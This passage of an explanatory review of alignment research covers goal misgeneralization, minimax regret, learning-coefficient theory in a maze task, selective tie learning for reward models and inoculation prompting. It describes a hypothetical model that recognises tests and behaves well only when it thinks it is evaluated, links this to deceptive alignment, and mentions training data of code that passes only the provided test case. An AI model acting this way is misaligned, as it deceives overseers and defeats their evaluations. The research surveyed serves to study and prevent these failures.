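*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) shows why a small share of separating levels may not be enough. Suppose the total reward in a level is between 0 and 1, and the intended and proxy goals conflict in 1% of levels. An agent that follows the proxy everywhere then loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the agent's average reward is within 0.02 of the best possible, it can stop with this agent. The same can happen whenever the share of separating levels is no larger than the allowed gap.

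Training permits the worst case in this theorem but won't necessarily produce it, and the CoinRun agents did better than that at 2%. But a designer who relies on a small share should train several agents, because with some mixtures in the English grammar experiments, models trained from different random seeds learned different rules.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a remedy based on regret, the difference between an agent's reward in a level and the best possible reward there. An adversary looks for the levels in which the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep moving it away from the corner. The researchers prove that an agent within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible score in later use, for any mix of the levels the adversary could choose from. The proof assumes that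 the agent can observe which level it is in.

In grid-world experiments, training methods based on this idea were more robust than training on randomly drawn levels, although they still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal. The designer doesn't have to know the proxy goal in advance, but the simulator must be able to produce levels where the intended and proxy goals conflict, and the reward must be correct in those levels. Both conditions are easy to meet in bracket-matching tasks.

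### A simpler policy that earns less

The adversary raises the cost of following the proxy. If that cost stays small, simplicity may decide the outcome even when the reward favours the intended goal. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the free-energy formula from labelled data to reinforcement learning. For a region of weights around one policy, it becomes

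F = nG + λ log n + smaller terms,

where n is the number of episodes, G is the policy's average regret and λ is its local learning coefficient (LLC). If a simple policy has a regret that is higher by δG and an LLC that is lower by δλ, the theory favours it as long as

n / log n < δλ / δG.

The two rules have equal loss on filtered bracket data, so more data can only strengthen the preference for the simpler one. With intended and proxy goals, enough episodes favour the policy with less regret, but training may end first.

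Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction with a mouse on an 11 × 11 grid. In the runs they analysed most closely, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The mouse's behaviour stayed the same for long periods and then changed quickly. They estimated the LLC of each policy in 25 runs.

| Policy, in order of appearance | Mean estimated LLC |
|---|---|
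| Move up or left with equal probability | 28 |
| Go to the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| Go straight to the cheese | 329 |

The last two LLCs differ by about 203. If going to the corner lowered average reward by only 0.01 (a figure chosen for illustration), the theory would favour that policy for about the first 250,000 episodes.

The policies appeared in the predicted order, from simple ones with high regret to complex ones with low regret. This is limited support for the theory, because a learner that merely found the easiest improvements first might go through the same stages. Elliott and colleagues also say that the theory's exact relation to gradient-based training is still unknown.

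The experiment also suggests caution about the 2% figure from CoinRun. These mice spent a long time heading for the corner even though the cheese could be anywhere in most episodes. The games and training algorithms differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but some tasks may need a larger share of situations that separate the intended goal from the proxy.

### The case for studying how data shape goals

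In *You Are What You Eat* (2025), Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues argue that this kind of ambiguity is central to AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system try to do what people want. Most current alignment methods work by changing the data a model learns from, whether developers use demonstrations, human preferences or written principles. The data influence which structures form inside the model, and those structures determine how it behaves in new situations. Developers choose the data and measure the behaviour but understand little about how one leads to the other.

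Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also consider unambiguous data. Suppose a developer provides thousands of pages of specifications, and only one way of behaving satisfies all of them. A simpler way might satisfy nearly all of them, and training on limited data could produce it instead, as with the mouse. Compressing a finished model to run on a phone could make this worse, because compression makes a model simpler but somewhat less accurate.

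The bracket experiments support the first part of this argument, since changing the mix of ambiguous strings changed which rule networks learned. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also argue that good behaviour is likely to be more complex than harmful alternatives, but they do not measure this, and the bracket experiments provide no evidence for it.

Wang and Murfet propose extending their re-weighting method from brackets to AI alignment by making unwanted solutions more complex. For language models, one target they suggest is to have no component that responds to patterns of deception in the data. They argue that deleting deceptive examples might not achieve this, because one pattern can be spread over many examples.

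The researchers describe these applications as possible future uses, and the method did not reliably produce the intended rule even on brackets. In their small language model, the measurements also took about 500 times as much computation as training. They expect this ratio to fall in larger models, because the computation needed for training grows with the square of model size, while the computation needed to measure a fixed number of components grows only in proportion to model size.

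Some researchers think trial and error will be enough to align AI systems, as it has largely been so far. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that engineers also developed steam engines by trial and error, but needed thermodynamics to run them safely at extreme pressures. The CoinRun result favours trial and error, since placing the coin at random in a few training levels greatly reduced the problem without any theory, but the researchers already knew which situations to add.

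### What the bracket task leaves out

A short program can label any bracket string correctly, but nobody can write such a program for goals like honesty or helpfulness. Nor does anyone have a complete list of the rival goals that fit the same training data. Even in CoinRun, it was hard to say which goal the agent had learned, because the part that chose its actions and the part that estimated its future reward followed different proxies. The estimates were highest by the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent went through it and continued right all 114 times it got there.

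A rival goal may also be something that helps achieve the intended one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. In another game, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A designer who had never thought of yellow gems would have had no reason to include one in training.

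Without a list of rivals, a developer could choose data by a general measure of quality. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) favours text from which a model keeps learning for a long time, since a model learns little from trivial text or random noise. In models with 1.3 billion weights, this raised average accuracy on ten benchmarks from 42.2% to 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for the best earlier method. The benchmarks measure general ability, so the gain doesn't show that choosing data this way would lead a model to the intended goal instead of a proxy.

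Another difference is that the bracket networks start with random weights, while developers usually adapt large models already trained on huge amounts of text. This pretraining can help, as it did when language models with more of it needed fewer separating examples to adopt a grammatical rule. But Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to evidence that further training can easily undo safety training, which suggests that safety training makes only shallow changes. If so, well-chosen safety training data might change a model's usual behaviour but leave much of what it learned earlier intact.

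In reinforcement learning, the agent's behavior also affects its training data. A bracket network trains on the same strings whichever rule it follows, but a mouse that always goes to the corner rarely visits the rest of the maze, so it gets little experience of finding cheese there. Elliott and colleagues allow for this in their theory by re-weighting each episode according to how likely the policy being considered would be to take the same actions. This corrects the average, but it can't add experience of situations that no earlier policy reached.

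A capable model might also recognise when developers are testing it. It could then follow the intended behaviour in every situation it identifies as training or a test, and the proxy behaviour everywhere else. Such a model would behave as intended even on test examples that separate the two behaviours. If it can recognise all of the developer's examples, adding more such examples cannot rule it out.

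A bracket network can show a similar pattern without recognising tests. For example, the hand-built transformer gives equal-count answers on some strings too long for its threshold. A model that recognised tests could choose its answers accordingly. No bracket network does this, so the bracket experiments can't indicate how likely this failure is. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues connect the failure to earlier work on deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because doing so serves some other goal.

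### Preference pairs marked as ties

Some of these obstacles matter less when developers can name the unwanted cue. For example, they already know that length and formatting bias preference training. Wang and colleagues call style biases a litmus test, because developers who can't control them have little reason to expect control over more important behaviour. Wang's team re-weighted preference data for a reward model and gained 14.2 points on pairs where style favours the wrong answer. A rival method, which edits internal features without retraining, gained at most 13.2 points. These gains are close and come from different models, so they don't show that changing the data works better than changing the model directly.

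Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, add pairs in which neither response is better. The two responses in a tie have the same quality but differ in the unwanted cue, and either one is equally likely to be marked as the winner. If m is the difference between the scores a model gives them, its average loss on the tie is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)], where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

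The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when m is zero. If the cue makes the model 88% confident in one response, m is 2 and the loss rises to 1.13. A tie is therefore a separating example, since a model that relies on the cue gives unequal scores where a model that judges by quality gives equal ones. Adding more ordinary pairs doesn't separate the two models, because the cue predicts the winner in those pairs too.

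Ties differ in how much they help. The force with which a tie pushes on the model is proportional to tanh(m/2), so a tie that the model already scores equally has no effect. Moya and colleagues therefore train a model on ordinary pairs, then pick the ties on which its scores differ most. They tested this on two tasks with a language model of about one billion weights:

- In the hotel task, the better hotel depended mainly on price, distance and star rating. Seven other details, such as the age of the building, also went with better hotels in training. To make a tie, the researchers replaced those seven details in the winning profile with another hotel's.
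- In the emoji task, the safer response was always better and usually had more emojis. A tie paired the safer response with a copy that had no emojis.

At test time, the cues pointed the other way. The table gives accuracy after training with 500 ties.

| Task | Ties chosen at random | Ties with the largest score differences |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. Selection mattered less as the number of ties approached the size of the whole pool. Even a correctly labelled tie can do harm by increasing reliance on the unwanted cues. In a simpler mathematical model, the researchers predicted that certain ties would have this effect, and all of them did.

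The selection rule requires only the model's scores, but someone still has to know the cues to build the ties. Removing emojis is easy, but making two answers that differ only in flattery would be much harder. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties for natural data and how many to use.

### Requesting the unwanted behaviour during training

Sometimes the only data available for teaching a useful skill also show bad behaviour. Two papers from October 2025 propose inoculation prompting, which keeps the responses unchanged but rewrites the training prompts to ask explicitly for the bad behaviour. Developers leave that request out when the model is later used.

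One of these papers, *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025), applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. Adding the single instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts almost completely prevented the wider misbehaviour for three datasets, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

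The other, also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), uses training prompts that ask for code that works on the provided test case and fails on all other inputs, paired with code that does this. The paper proposes that a prompt works better the more strongly it brings out the behaviour before training. A developer could use this to compare candidate prompts without training on each one.

Inoculation seems to work by making the data ambiguous. Bad responses to ordinary prompts fit the rule "behave badly", and adding a request for bad behavior to the prompts makes the responses also fit the rule "behave badly when asked to". A model that already follows instructions needs to change less to adopt the second rule. This explanation is tentative, and the paper on emergent misalignment leaves a fuller account to future work. If this explanation is right, the method depends on pretraining and has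 no equivalent for a bracket network with random initial weights, which can't understand a request.

*Shifting the Gradient* (2026) found that inoculation suppressed other traits in the same data more strongly when the model was trained to predict every word of a conversation rather than only the assistant's replies. That could be a drawback if some of those traits are useful.

A model that learns to behave badly on request may also do so for requests other than the one used in training. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow what triggers the bad behavior. It adds the request only to examples that mix wanted and unwanted traits. The clean examples get neutral prompts, unrelated statements, prompts that ask for the opposite, or the original request with an instruction not to follow it. Prompts of the last kind are separating examples for the trigger, because a model that misbehaves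 whenever the request's wording appears would get them wrong. The paper reports that this approach narrows the trigger and preserves the wanted traits.
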